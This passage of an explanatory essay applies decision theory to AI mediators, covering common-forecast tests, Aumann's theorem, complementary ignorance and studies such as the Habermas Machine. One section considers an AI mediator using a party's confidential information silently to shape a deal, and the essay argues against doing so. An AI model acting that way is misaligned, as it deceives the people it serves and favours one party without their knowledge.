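The charge must also be large enough to outweigh what a lie would gain. Alice's smallest useful lie is to report just under 55%, which is low enough to make the robot split a green cake. This lie raises her expected charge by 0.35², or about 0.12, times the charge for being completely wrong. To outweigh her gain of 2, the charge for being completely wrong would have to be more than about 16 units of utility, over half the value of a whole cake.

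Scoring rules have other limits. They work only if somebody eventually observes the event. If the parties reject the referee, nobody will learn how the referee would have ruled. People who dislike risk may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. No later event can be used to score statements of value, so a party can still exaggerate how much it needs a refund.

An honest party may also give a reason that did not lead to its decision. People sometimes decide first and look for reasons when asked, and language models have a similar weakness. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) cites research in which a model's written reasoning steps often did not drive its predictions. A mediator can reduce this risk by asking the parties for forecasts before it shows anyone a proposal, when they have no decision to defend. It can then use each party's answers to predict a choice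 that party hasn't yet made. If the buyer wants the referee because she is 90% sure of winning, she should prefer the half refund when asked to suppose that the odds are even.

Asking people about their values can change the values they report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people read real dilemmas, wrote the advice they would give and filled in a standard values questionnaire. Some then talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model's instructions named no values and barred it from recommending an action, yet the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns. A mediator that discusses a dispute with each side before asking what matters to them may therefore record values it has just changed.

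Conversation can also move the parties further apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares talking to language models with deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss public questions with one another. The models shifted people's views much as the polls did. But views became more spread out after people talked to the models, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on one set of questions and 0.10 on another. In the original polls it had fallen by 0.13. These were views on public questions, not probabilities, so whether forecasts would also spread out is unknown.

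A short, fixed questionnaire completed before any conversation avoids some of this. It may also capture values better than a model can infer them from chat. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from a survey and which a model had inferred from their conversations. Three-quarters preferred the survey's chart. The model did better on some questions that people had found ambiguous, and worse on values that had never come up in conversation. A mediator could reasonably start with the questionnaire and use conversation to clear up inconsistent answers.

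### How finely to describe an outcome

Even honest, well-considered answers depend on the mediator's list of outcomes. Mongin cites a criticism, made by the philosopher John Broome and by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, that what decision theorists call an outcome is itself an uncertain prospect. For example, the outcome "the bridge opens" could lead to a surge in imports or change very little. The mediator has to stop tracing consequences at some point, and the diagnosis can depend on which point they choose.

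Hild, Jeffrey and Risse illustrate this with another Alice and Bob, who are having dinner and must order the same courses. The menu lists a dessert but not what it is. Skipping dessert is worth 0 to each of them.

| What dessert turns out to be | Alice's probability | Value to Alice | Bob's probability | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | 3/4 | 16 | 1/4 | −32 |
| Ice cream of either flavour | 1/4 | −16 | 3/4 | 16 |
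| Chocolate ice cream | 1/8 | 68 | 1/2 | −136 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 1/8 | −100 | 1/4 | 320 |

Alice expects 8 from dessert and Bob expects 4, so both want it. Each person's values for the two flavours average to their value for ice cream, so a more detailed description doesn't change either person's mind.

The diagnosis depends on how finely the mediator divides the outcomes. If it lists only "dessert" and "no dessert", Alice and Bob both like dessert and seem to share a reason. Once it separates pie from ice cream, their forecasts conflict, because Alice likes pie and expects it, while Bob likes ice cream and expects that. No shared forecast would make both want dessert, since Alice wants it only if the chance of ice cream is below 1/2, and Bob only if that chance is above 2/3.

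When the mediator also separates the flavours, such a forecast exists again. If both were certain of ice cream and thought chocolate twice as likely as vanilla, Alice would expect 12 and Bob would expect 16. As the list gets longer, the same agreement therefore passes the common-forecast test, then fails it, then passes again, although nobody has changed their mind.

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse use the example to criticise *ex post aggregation*, in which an overseer combines the parties' values separately from their forecasts. Suppose the overseer adds up the values and averages the probabilities. If "dessert" is treated as a single outcome, it scores 8 + 4 = 12. If pie and ice cream are treated as separate outcomes, each has an average probability of 1/2 and their summed values are −16 and 0, so dessert scores −8. If the flavours are separated too, dessert scores 12 again. The overseer's decision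 about whether to order dessert therefore changes each time the outcomes are divided more finely.

In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) show that for some figures the reversals never end, a problem they call "flipping". Hild's *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* extends the result to almost any rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs, including every Pareto-optimal one. A complete description of everything the parties care about would stop the reversals, but Hild, Jeffrey and Risse think producing one is beyond human powers. They conclude that ex post aggregation "looks like a pipe dream".

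That seems too pessimistic for a mediator working on a particular deal. The dessert example depends on values that spread further apart with each new detail, from 16 and −32 to 320 and −136, so it shows that a diagnosis can keep changing, but not that it usually will. A mediator can give both parties the same list of outcomes and split any outcome that either would value quite differently after learning more. It can then add one more level of detail to check whether the diagnosis changes, and tell the parties if it does. Stopping too early is also risky. If the list for the jersey dispute contains only "a fair hearing", the buyer and the seller will both approve of it, and the record won't show that they expect opposite results.

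### What AI mediators measure now

The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, measures endorsement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 participants. People in small groups considered a question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, and each rated their agreement and wrote a few sentences of opinion. One language model then drafted 16 possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. The system repeated this to produce four statements for the members to vote on. They criticised the one they chose, and the system used their criticisms to write revised versions for a final vote.

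Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were untrained, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Participants often changed their views and moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements incorporated dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. They replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample.

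None of these measurements would reveal a clash of forecasts. In one session on compulsory voting, the machine produced a statement proposing that the government encourage turnout without forcing anyone to vote, an idea that none of the participants had raised. Suppose two members from rival parties support such a plan because each expects the extra voters to favour her own party. The machine would correctly predict that both would endorse the statement, which would count as a success. Members can mention their expectations in their written opinions, but they are never asked for probabilities, and the election that selects the statements uses only predicted rankings.

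Later systems have used other measures of agreement. In Briman, Shapiro and Talmon's *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a mediator drafts texts, such as a community's constitution, that a majority can support. In the basic model, each person's ideal text is a point in space, and the person accepts a draft if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. A single point can't show whether someone likes a clause for its own sake or because of what they expect it to cause. The thesis *Beyond Majority* argues that AI tools for building consensus should measure preferences, uncertainty and the reasoning behind disagreements, and check that those measurements are valid. Its policy-rewriting system raised agreement among simulated respondents, but the simulation was poorly calibrated, so the thesis treats the result as a way to screen ideas, not as a forecast of how the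 public would respond.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, compared the reasons that AI agents wrote when they reached the same answer. Five agents decided whether to keep or remove 600 comments from a collection of annotated hate speech. All five ran on the same language model, but their instructions gave them different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The agents agreed on 142 comments, and on 118 of these their written reasons were dissimilar.

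Wawer and Chudziak interpret this sort of agreement as a sign that the verdict is robust. Their data give that reading some support, since human annotators disagreed least about those 118 comments. Different reasons might also be reassuring when they don't conflict, as when one moderator removes a threat because it is harmful and another because it is illegal. The duellists' reasons do conflict, because each man's reason for fighting implies that the other should back down. A text-similarity score can't distinguish these cases. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), the same researchers' follow-up with 1,000 comments, cautions that such scores give no direct access to the underlying reasoning.

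Wang and Yang looked for incompatible reasons in medical question answering. In their example, three agents all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect through three mutually exclusive mechanisms. In their experiments, three agents answered about 1,000 exam-style questions from two collections, first alone and then after one round of debate. Among agents who gave the same answer, debate cut the rate of detected contradictions from 10.4% to 3.5% on one collection and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The agents' reasoning also became slightly less similar, a pattern Wang and Yang call the "consistency illusion".

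The loss of similarity was clearer on the collection with more answer options. The fall in contradictions is less certain, because the analysis excluded questions that debate left without a majority answer. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those questions, the contradiction rate was higher after debate than among agents who never conferred.

Wang and Yang then required each agent to state a specific claim, name the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. The agents' reasoning became much more similar, although a shared format alone probably makes texts look more alike. A mediator could similarly ask human parties what result they expect from a deal and why, and then have them respond to the other side's expectation.

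These experiments test whether agents with no stake in the outcome reason alike, not whether people who want opposite things are relying on opposite forecasts. No published study appears to have tested whether an AI mediator can detect such a clash. Researchers could test this by giving simulated parties known forecasts and values, some of them opposed, letting the mediator broker agreements, and counting how often it identifies the ones that depend on a clash. They would also need to count false alarms, since a mediator that treated every difference of opinion as a clash would be of little use.

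## Sharing what each party knows before judging the agreement

The buyer in the jersey dispute puts the chance of a full refund at 90% and the seller puts it at 10%, but the mediator doesn't yet know why their forecasts differ. The buyer may have a screenshot of the original listing that the seller has never seen. Showing it to the seller could resolve the difference, but it might also end their agreement. Before deciding how much weight to give the agreement, a mediator should find out whether the parties have different information and let them update on it. It should do this even when their forecasts match, because people with different information can reach the same wrong answer.

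### When everyone makes the same mistake

Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Carol draws a ball, looks at it privately and puts it back, and then Dan does the same. An observer who sees neither ball asks each of them separately how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, meaning zero or two. All three know the proportions and the procedure.

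If Carol drew a white ball, the total is even only if Dan drew a white ball too, so she answers 10%. If she drew a black ball, the total is even only if Dan drew a black ball too, so she answers 90%. Dan reasons the same way.

| Balls drawn | How often this happens | Carol and Dan's answers | Is the total even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1% | 10% and 10% | Yes |
| One of each | 18% | 10% and 90% | No |
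| Both black | 81% | 90% and 90% | Yes |

When Carol and Dan both give an even total a 10% chance, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. An observer who adopted their shared forecast, or averaged their two answers, would also wrongly give it a 10% chance.

Now suppose Carol and Dan can choose between a bet that pays them both if the total is odd and one that pays them both if it is even. After drawing two white balls, each is 90% sure the total is odd, so both choose the first bet, which is certain to lose. They want the same result and expect it for the same reason, so their unanimity is genuine in Mongin's sense. A mediator that checked only for conflicting reasons would approve the bet.

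The example works only if Carol and Dan update on different private information and don't hear each other's forecasts, and the observer hears their forecasts but not that information. If Carol and Dan learn that they both said 10%, each realises that the other drew a white ball. Both switch to 100%, and the observer can safely adopt their new forecast. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of such exchanges, there is a more complicated case in which the shared forecast is still wrong.

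### Complementary ignorance

*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) uses the term *complementary ignorance* for cases in which people agree only because each lacks information that the other has. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example. Carol and Dan can choose between two bets on a three-horse race. The first pays each of them $1 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the second pays each of them $1 if horse 3 wins. At first they think all three horses are equally likely to win.

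Carol then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, so she gives horses 2 and 3 a 50% chance each. Dan learns privately that horse 2 can't run, so he gives horses 1 and 3 a 50% chance each. Both now think the two bets are equally good. If the first bet paid $1.10 instead of $1, both would prefer it, because each would expect 55 cents from it and 50 cents from the second. But together the two facts leave only horse 3 in the race, so the first bet can't win.

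A mediator that asked only about the chance of winning each bet would find that Carol and Dan had the same forecast and the same interests. It would learn more by asking about each horse, since Carol gives horse 1 no chance and Dan gives horse 2 none. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue more generally, in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to confirm that they agree on the odds already knows enough to combine their private information.

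This works well when the information rules something out completely. But most evidence only shifts the odds, and a party may also give something zero probability out of overconfidence, as did the party on the frozen lake who thought no move could go astray. A mediator should ask what a zero probability is based on before treating it as fact.

The mediator's own forecast may not protect the parties either. In Pivato and Tchouante's example, the planner and the two individuals each have private information, and all three give the same event a 75% chance. Combining any two people's information shows that the event is impossible.

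These examples count against Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's proposal for handling spurious unanimity, which is to respect a shared preference only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. That rule does not support the duel, but it does support the losing bet on horses 1 and 2. A defender could reply that the rule is meant for the forecasts people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the distinction between forecasts made before and after receiving private information is partly a matter of convention, and that the forecasts that matter in real decisions have usually been updated already.

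### What a full exchange should achieve

Brandl notes that complementary ignorance disappears if people can exchange their private information and have a common interest in doing so. They may not even need to exchange the information itself. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same forecast, and their updated forecasts for some event are common knowledge, those updated forecasts must be equal, even if the two have quite different evidence and never reveal it.

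To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Carol puts the event at 70%. In every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, Carol's private information would lead her to say 70%, since otherwise her forecast would not be common knowledge. The average probability of the event across those situations, weighted by the probabilities she and Dan both started with, is therefore 70%. If Dan's forecast were commonly known to be 40%, that average would also have to be 40% by the same argument, which is a contradiction.

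Two people can know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Aumann gives a counterexample that can be adapted to four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Carol and Dan are estimating the chance that a hidden card is a 1 or a 4. Carol knows only whether it is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and Dan knows only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Carol's forecast is 1/2 and Dan's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's forecast.

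Suppose they now start announcing their forecasts. Dan says 1/3, so everyone learns that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Carol would now know that and drop her forecast to zero. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Dan can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well. A mediator that stops after one round of forecasts can miss revisions like Dan's, which came from hearing Carol repeat her forecast.

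Forecasts also don't show how much evidence they are based on. In another of Aumann's examples, Carol and Dan start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Carol tosses it once and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Dan tosses it once and gets tails, so he says 1/3. If they know that each had one toss, they can infer both results and settle on 1/2. But Carol would also say 2/3 after three heads and a tail, and Dan would say 1/3 after one head and three tails. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may give more weight to their own tosses.

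By Aumann's theorem, they would still agree eventually if they kept exchanging forecasts, but they could agree at once by describing their tosses. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows. Interpreting that summary takes a lot of skill, so a mediator should have the parties exchange evidence as well as forecasts.

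Earlier forecasts are worth keeping too. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts forecasting a disease outbreak. One gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while the other is certain of a severe one. After they learn that there is an outbreak, the first becomes certain that it is mild. The two experts now sound equally confident, and only someone who remembers their original forecasts would know that one had thought any outbreak unlikely.

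### Why the other side's "yes" is evidence

People who bet against each other have a further reason to reconsider, which is that the other person wants the bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this idea into what economists call the no-trade theorem. It makes four assumptions:

- The traders are risk-averse, or at least don't enjoy risk for its own sake.
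- Before any private information arrives, they have already made every trade that could benefit one of them without hurting another, as each judges it.
- They agree on how to interpret new information, although they may disagree about how likely the events it bears on are.
- It is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone finds it acceptable.

Under these assumptions, private information can't give anyone a reason to trade. The traders are at most indifferent to trading, and if they are strictly risk-averse, they won't trade at all.

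Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the role of common knowledge with a one-dollar bet. Suppose Carol wins if the harvest is good and Dan wins if the harvest is bad. There are five possible crop reports.

| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

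Neither of them sees the whole report. Carol learns only which of three groups it belongs to: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Dan learns only whether it belongs to {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose it is report 3. Carol knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a good harvest at 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Dan knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of a bad harvest at 2/3. Both want the bet, although anyone who saw the whole report would call it even.

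Carol can learn from Dan's acceptance if she considers how he reasons about her. If the report is 4, Dan knows only that it is 4 or 5, and puts a bad harvest at 5/9. If he considered only those odds, it seems he would accept whether the report was 3 or 4, and Carol would learn nothing from his "yes". But he can also work out that Carol would refuse under report 5, because she would know the harvest was probably bad. So if he sees that the report is 4 or 5 and Carol accepts, he can infer that it is 4, which favours her. He should therefore refuse whenever he sees 4 or 5. Once Carol understands this, she can infer from Dan's acceptance that the report is 3 and the bet is even. If she is slightly risk-averse, she declines.

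The theorem doesn't cover the jersey dispute directly, because the buyer and seller haven't already made every worthwhile deal, and ending the quarrel has value in itself. But its reasoning is still useful to them. Before they accept the referee, a mediator could ask each why the other is so confident. A seller who can't answer may want to find out whether the buyer has proof.

### Why disagreement can survive

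Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's forecasts about the cake and still disagree. If both update correctly, Aumann's theorem implies that they must have started with different forecasts. Sharing more evidence may then bring their forecasts closer without ever making them agree.

Suppose one person is 80% sure that a supplier will deliver on time and another is 20% sure. Their odds are 4 to 1 for and 4 to 1 against. They then see a report that both consider twice as likely if the supplier is reliable as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds of on-time delivery, which takes the first person to about 89% and the second to about 33%, so the gap shrinks only from 60 points to about 56. If they had considered the report sixteen times as likely, they would have reached about 98% and 80%. As long as they agree on what the evidence means, the optimist's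 odds stay sixteen times the pessimist's, however much they learn. If they disagree about what it means, it can push them further apart.

Scholars disagree about whether reasonable people can start with different forecasts. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily". But he didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. Brandl similarly notes that someone who doubts another person's rationality may hear that person's forecast without changing their own, and suggests that the duel is plausibly such a case. Each gentleman may think the other is just vain about his shooting.

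A mediator can easily mistake this kind of distrust for a deep difference in starting forecasts, because the two look the same from outside. But a track record or an independent check may reduce distrust, while either would do much less to narrow a real difference in starting forecasts.

### How far people converge in practice

Exchanging reasons left people far apart on at least one very hard question, the risk AI poses to humanity. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about this risk and 11 sceptics for what it calls an adversarial collaboration, a structured effort by opponents to find out why they disagree. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records in predicting world events,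 gave 0.12%.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement didn't come from unequal access to information or a lack of exposure to other views. If it had, he argued, people's beliefs would have changed more after so much contact with new information and opposing arguments. That is a reasonable reading, but beliefs could also have changed little because participants distrusted each other's judgement, or because some of what they knew was hard to put into words.

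This was also close to a worst case for convergence. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and nobody can check the answer for decades. A dispute over what a listing said is much easier to settle, since one document may be enough.

On more ordinary questions, views moved closer together in the Habermas Machine's groups but further apart after the *DeliberationBench* conversations. Neither study shows how far two parties' probabilities would converge when both stand to gain from a deal.

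A mediator could investigate why the parties' forecasts differ by recording them three times: before any exchange, after the parties have seen each other's evidence, and after they have heard each other's forecasts. If the gap closes at the second recording, the parties mostly lacked information. If it closes only at the third, they may have inferred something from each other's confidence, or they may just have given way. A gap that remains at the third suggests distrust or different starting forecasts, and the mediator will have to judge the agreement while the parties still disagree about what will happen.

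### When the AI has heard both sides in confidence

All of this assumes that the parties will share what they know. They will often tell a mediator things they wouldn't tell each other, so an AI that talks to each side privately may be the only participant able to combine the facts. It could ask permission to pass on each fact, reveal only that the parties disagree, or use the facts to shape its proposals without disclosing them. The problems described here with each option are inferences from the theory, since the research on complementary ignorance is about planners, not AI mediators.

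Asking permission works best when the parties want the same thing. Carol and Dan would both reveal what they know about the horses, since they win or lose together. But the buyer with the screenshot has a good reason to refuse. In the earlier example, she valued the referee at 90 and the half refund at 60. If the seller saw the screenshot and raised his estimate of a full refund from 10% to 80%, the referee would be worth only 20 to him, and he would insist on the half refund. She would then lose 30 by her own estimate.

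Parties can also release only the facts that help them. The mediator can reduce this problem by agreeing on rules with the parties before anyone confides in it. For example, each side could agree to disclose any document it plans to show the referee. The buyer might accept such a rule before she knows which side it will help.

Even revealing only the disagreement can expose the fact the mediator promised to protect. The mediator might tell both sides that each expects to win and that their estimates of their own chances add up to 180%. This gives each of them a reason to think again, but it may also reveal what the other knows. In the urn example, telling Carol that Dan said 10% also tells her that he drew a white ball. Similarly, a seller who hears that the buyer is 90% sure may guess that she has proof. If he doesn't, he may attribute her confidence to stubbornness and learn nothing.

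This approach also fails in the horse race, where there is no disagreement to reveal because both parties give each bet a 50% chance. The mediator couldn't safely announce just its conclusion that horse 3 is certain to win either, because Carol already knows that horse 1 is out and would work out what Dan had said.

The third option, silent use, avoids explicit disclosure. The AI could steer Carol and Dan towards the bet on horse 3 without explaining why, or never suggest the referee to the buyer and the seller. The parties then couldn't correct a fact the AI had misunderstood, and they would agree to a deal without knowing what it was based on. Once people realised the AI worked this way, they could read its proposals for clues about the other side's secrets, just as traders read each other's willingness to trade. They might also stop confiding in it, or feed it false facts to get better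 proposals.

Silent use of a party's secret is hard to justify even if the AI gets its facts right. The parties will usually give permission if their interests coincide, so the AI doesn't need to act in secret. When their interests conflict, using one party's secret to shape the deal means siding with the other. For example, if the AI drops the referee because of the screenshot, it protects the seller with information the buyer gave it in confidence. The main exception is a fact whose use would benefit both sides but which a party isn't free to release, such as an employer's trade secret.

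Sharing a party's information only with its permission, under rules agreed in advance, therefore seems the best default. The parties should know from the start that this will leave some facts undisclosed, so that neither takes the mediator's silence to mean that it has found nothing wrong.

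## Testing whether any shared forecast supports the agreement

The parties may still expect different things from the same act after sharing everything they are willing to share. A mediator that can't tell whose forecast is better can still check whether they would agree if they all had the same forecast. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) turned this idea into the common-forecast test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Alice and Bob's betting policy for the cake failed this test.

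### Two trades with the same mathematics

Gilboa and colleagues start with a trade in fruit. Two people each have one apple and one banana. The first thinks an apple is worth two bananas, and the second thinks a banana is worth two apples. They swap, so the first has both apples and the second has both bananas, and each is better off.

In the second trade, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Neither minds taking risks. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is above $100 and that Bill will get both if it isn't. Each expects 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, which is more than the dollar each started with.

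To Ann, a dollar she receives only if oil is expensive is worth twice as much as a dollar she receives only if it is cheap, just as an apple is worth two bananas to the first fruit trader. An economist can therefore treat the two kinds of dollar as two goods and use the same equations for both trades.

But people can be wrong about the price of oil in a way that they can't be wrong about liking apples. If the first fruit trader had no use for bananas and the second had no use for apples, the swap would make even more sense. If Ann were certain that oil would be expensive and Bill were certain that it would be cheap, though, one of them would have to be mistaken. The fruit traders could also lose a little fruit in the exchange and both still gain, whereas if the oil bet cost anything to arrange, at least one of Ann and Bill would expect to lose under any forecast they shared.

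The terms of a deal don't always show whether the parties are trading because their tastes differ or because their forecasts do. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a ring on sale for $100. If the buyer finds the ring beautiful, the two trade because their tastes differ. If the buyer thinks it can reveal the future and the seller thinks that is nonsense, they trade because their forecasts differ, even though the ring and the price are the same.

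Some decision theorists would reject this distinction. They regard probabilities and utilities only as parts of a formula that describes people's choices, so they see a difference in one as no more suspect than a difference in the other. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people treat the two differently in practice. People argue about probabilities, revise them in response to evidence and ask experts for them, but nobody asks an expert what their tastes should be. The test would be unnecessary if scientists could measure every probability, because any disagreement would then be a measurement error. It is meant for the many cases, such as oil prices, where people can give reasons for a forecast but nobody can prove it correct.

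### How the test works

An act passes the common-forecast test if it meets two conditions:

1. Every affected party prefers the act to the alternative, judging by its own forecast. A party is affected if the choice makes a difference to it in at least one state.
2. There is some single forecast that would make every affected party prefer the act if they all held it.

Nobody has to believe the shared forecast. Gayer and colleagues compare the overseer to a mother whose two children want to make a trade. She may not know which child is wrong about the future, but she can ask them for one consistent story that explains why both should want the trade. If they can't give her such a story, at least one of them must be mistaken.

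To apply the second condition, a mediator lists the states and works out each party's gain in each one, meaning the utility of the act minus the utility of the alternative. A loss counts as a negative gain. It then looks for probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ that are not negative, that add up to 1, and that satisfy the following for every affected party:

*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*g*ₙ > 0

Here *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are that party's gains in the *n* states. Gayer and colleagues look for the forecast that makes the smallest of the parties' expected gains as large as possible. If that smallest gain is above zero, the act passes. Because all these conditions are linear, the search is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly even with many parties and states.

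The calculation doesn't use the parties' forecasts, because their consent already shows that the first condition holds and the second depends only on their utilities. This helps a mediator whose parties won't reveal their forecasts or might lie about them. The mediator also doesn't need to compare one party's utility with another's. Doubling all of Ann's gains and losses, for example, would not change which forecasts favour her.

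| Act | Gains in the first state | Gains in the second state | Shared forecasts that favour everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil bet | Expensive oil: Ann +1, Bill −1 | Cheap oil: Ann −1, Bill +1 | None. Ann needs a chance of expensive oil above 1/2, and Bill needs one below 1/2 |
| Duel | First man would win: +1 to him, −5 to the second | Second man would win: −5 to the first, +1 to him | None. The first man needs a chance of winning above 5/6, and the second needs that chance to be below 1/6 |
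| Referee in the jersey dispute | Full refund: buyer +40, seller −60 | No refund: buyer −60, seller +40 | None. The buyer needs a chance of a refund above 60%, and the seller needs one below 40% |
| Start-up | Success: Agnes +5, Barry +5 | Failure: Agnes 0, Barry −1 | Any chance of success above 1/6 |

The figures for the referee compare each ruling with the half refund, which each side scored at 60 out of 100.

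Gilboa and colleagues use the start-up as their example of a deal that should pass the test. Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is only 30%. He agrees to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit.

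Agnes can't lose money on this deal, so any chance of success is enough for her. Barry gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, his expected gain in millions of dollars is 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1. He is indifferent to risk, so the deal is worth it to him whenever this is positive, which happens when *p* is above 1/6. At his own estimate of 30%, he expects to gain $0.8 million.

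Agnes and Barry's forecasts differ by 60 percentage points, compared with 33 for Ann and Bill. Agnes and Barry's deal still passes the test because both would want to go ahead even if one persuaded the other. A mediator that rejected every deal between people with different forecasts would block this useful investment, and one that looked only at the size of the disagreement would wrongly flag Agnes and Barry's deal instead of Ann and Bill's.

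The mediator has to test all the parties together, because testing them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three partners are considering a venture with three possible results, and each favours a different one. Each partner gains 2 if their favoured result happens and loses 1 otherwise, so each wants the venture only if they think that result is more than 1/3 likely. Any two of them could share a forecast that supports the venture for both, such as 40% for each of their results and 20% for the third. But no forecast supports it for all three, because three probabilities above 1/3 would add up to more than 1.

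### How to prove that no forecast will work

A mediator can show that an act passes the second condition by naming one forecast under which it favours everyone. Showing that an act fails means ruling out infinitely many forecasts, but Gilboa and colleagues prove that a single set of weights is enough to do this. An act fails exactly when the mediator can give the parties nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of their gains zero or less in every state.

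In the duel, equal weights work: the weighted gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 whichever man would win. They also work for the referee, where the weighted gain is −10 in both states, and for the oil bet, where it is zero in both. No weights work for the start-up, because both parties gain if it succeeds.

Weights like these rule out any forecast that gives every party a positive expected gain. Under such a forecast, the weighted sum of the parties' expected gains would be positive. But that sum equals the average of the weighted gain over the states. Since the weighted gain is never above zero in any state, its average can't be above zero either, whatever the probabilities.

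Conversely, whenever no forecast works, suitable weights can be found. Gilboa and colleagues prove this using a game between an advocate of the act and a critic. The advocate picks a state, the critic picks a party without knowing the advocate's choice, and the advocate's score is that party's gain in that state. Either player may choose at random. The advocate's probabilities for the states serve as a forecast, and the critic's probabilities for the parties serve as weights.

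By the minimax theorem, the highest average score the advocate can guarantee equals the lowest the critic can hold her to. If this score is positive, the advocate has a forecast under which every party gains. If it is zero or negative, the critic has weights that leave the group no better off in any state. In the duel, the advocate's best forecast is even odds, the critic's best choice is equal weights, and the score is −2.

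Gilboa and colleagues also use an idea from Harsanyi to interpret the weights as the chances that someone will become each party, before she knows which one she will be. If she had an even chance of being either duellist, the duel would be worth −2 to her no matter who was the better shot, so there is no state in which she would be glad of it. An act passes only if, whatever her chances of becoming each party, there is some state in which she would be glad of the act.

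This result is useful to an AI mediator because it lets the mediator support either verdict with evidence that people can check by hand, without having to trust the program that found it. The mediator can show them the forecast if the act passes the test, or the weights if it fails.

### Sharing risk and betting

A start-up can create wealth, so everyone might gain from one. A deal that only moves money between people can also pass the test if it reduces the risks they already face. Suppose a hill farmer earns 9 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, while a valley farmer earns 3 in a wet year and 9 in a dry one. They dislike risk equally, and together they always earn 12.

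Suppose they agree that whoever has the good year gives the other 2. Each would then have 7 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. If wet and dry years are equally likely, each still averages 6 but with less variation, so both prefer the deal and it passes. Suppose instead that whoever has the *bad* year gives the other 2. Each would then have 11 in a good year and 1 in a bad one. The hill farmer would want this only if a wet year was more than 50% likely, and the valley farmer only if a dry year was, so no shared forecast supports the deal and it fails.

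Gilboa and colleagues prove that this holds generally for two people with the same aversion to risk and a fixed total to divide between two states. Suppose that, in each state, whoever had more before a trade still has more after it. The trade passes the second condition if it brings each person closer to having the same amount in both states, and fails if it takes them further away. An overseer can tell whether it passes from the payments alone.

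They define a *bet* as a trade in which each person starts with an amount that doesn't depend on the state, and the trade adds nothing to the total in any state. Everyone involved agrees to the trade, wants more money, and doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake. The oil bet fits this definition because Ann and Bill each start with a guaranteed dollar and have two dollars between them at the end.

A bet of this kind always fails the test. Someone who doesn't enjoy risk will swap a certain amount for an uncertain one only if they expect to end up with more on average. If everyone wanted the bet under the same forecast, each person would expect to end up with more than they started with, so the group's expected total would rise. But the bet doesn't increase the total in any state, so it can't increase the expected total.

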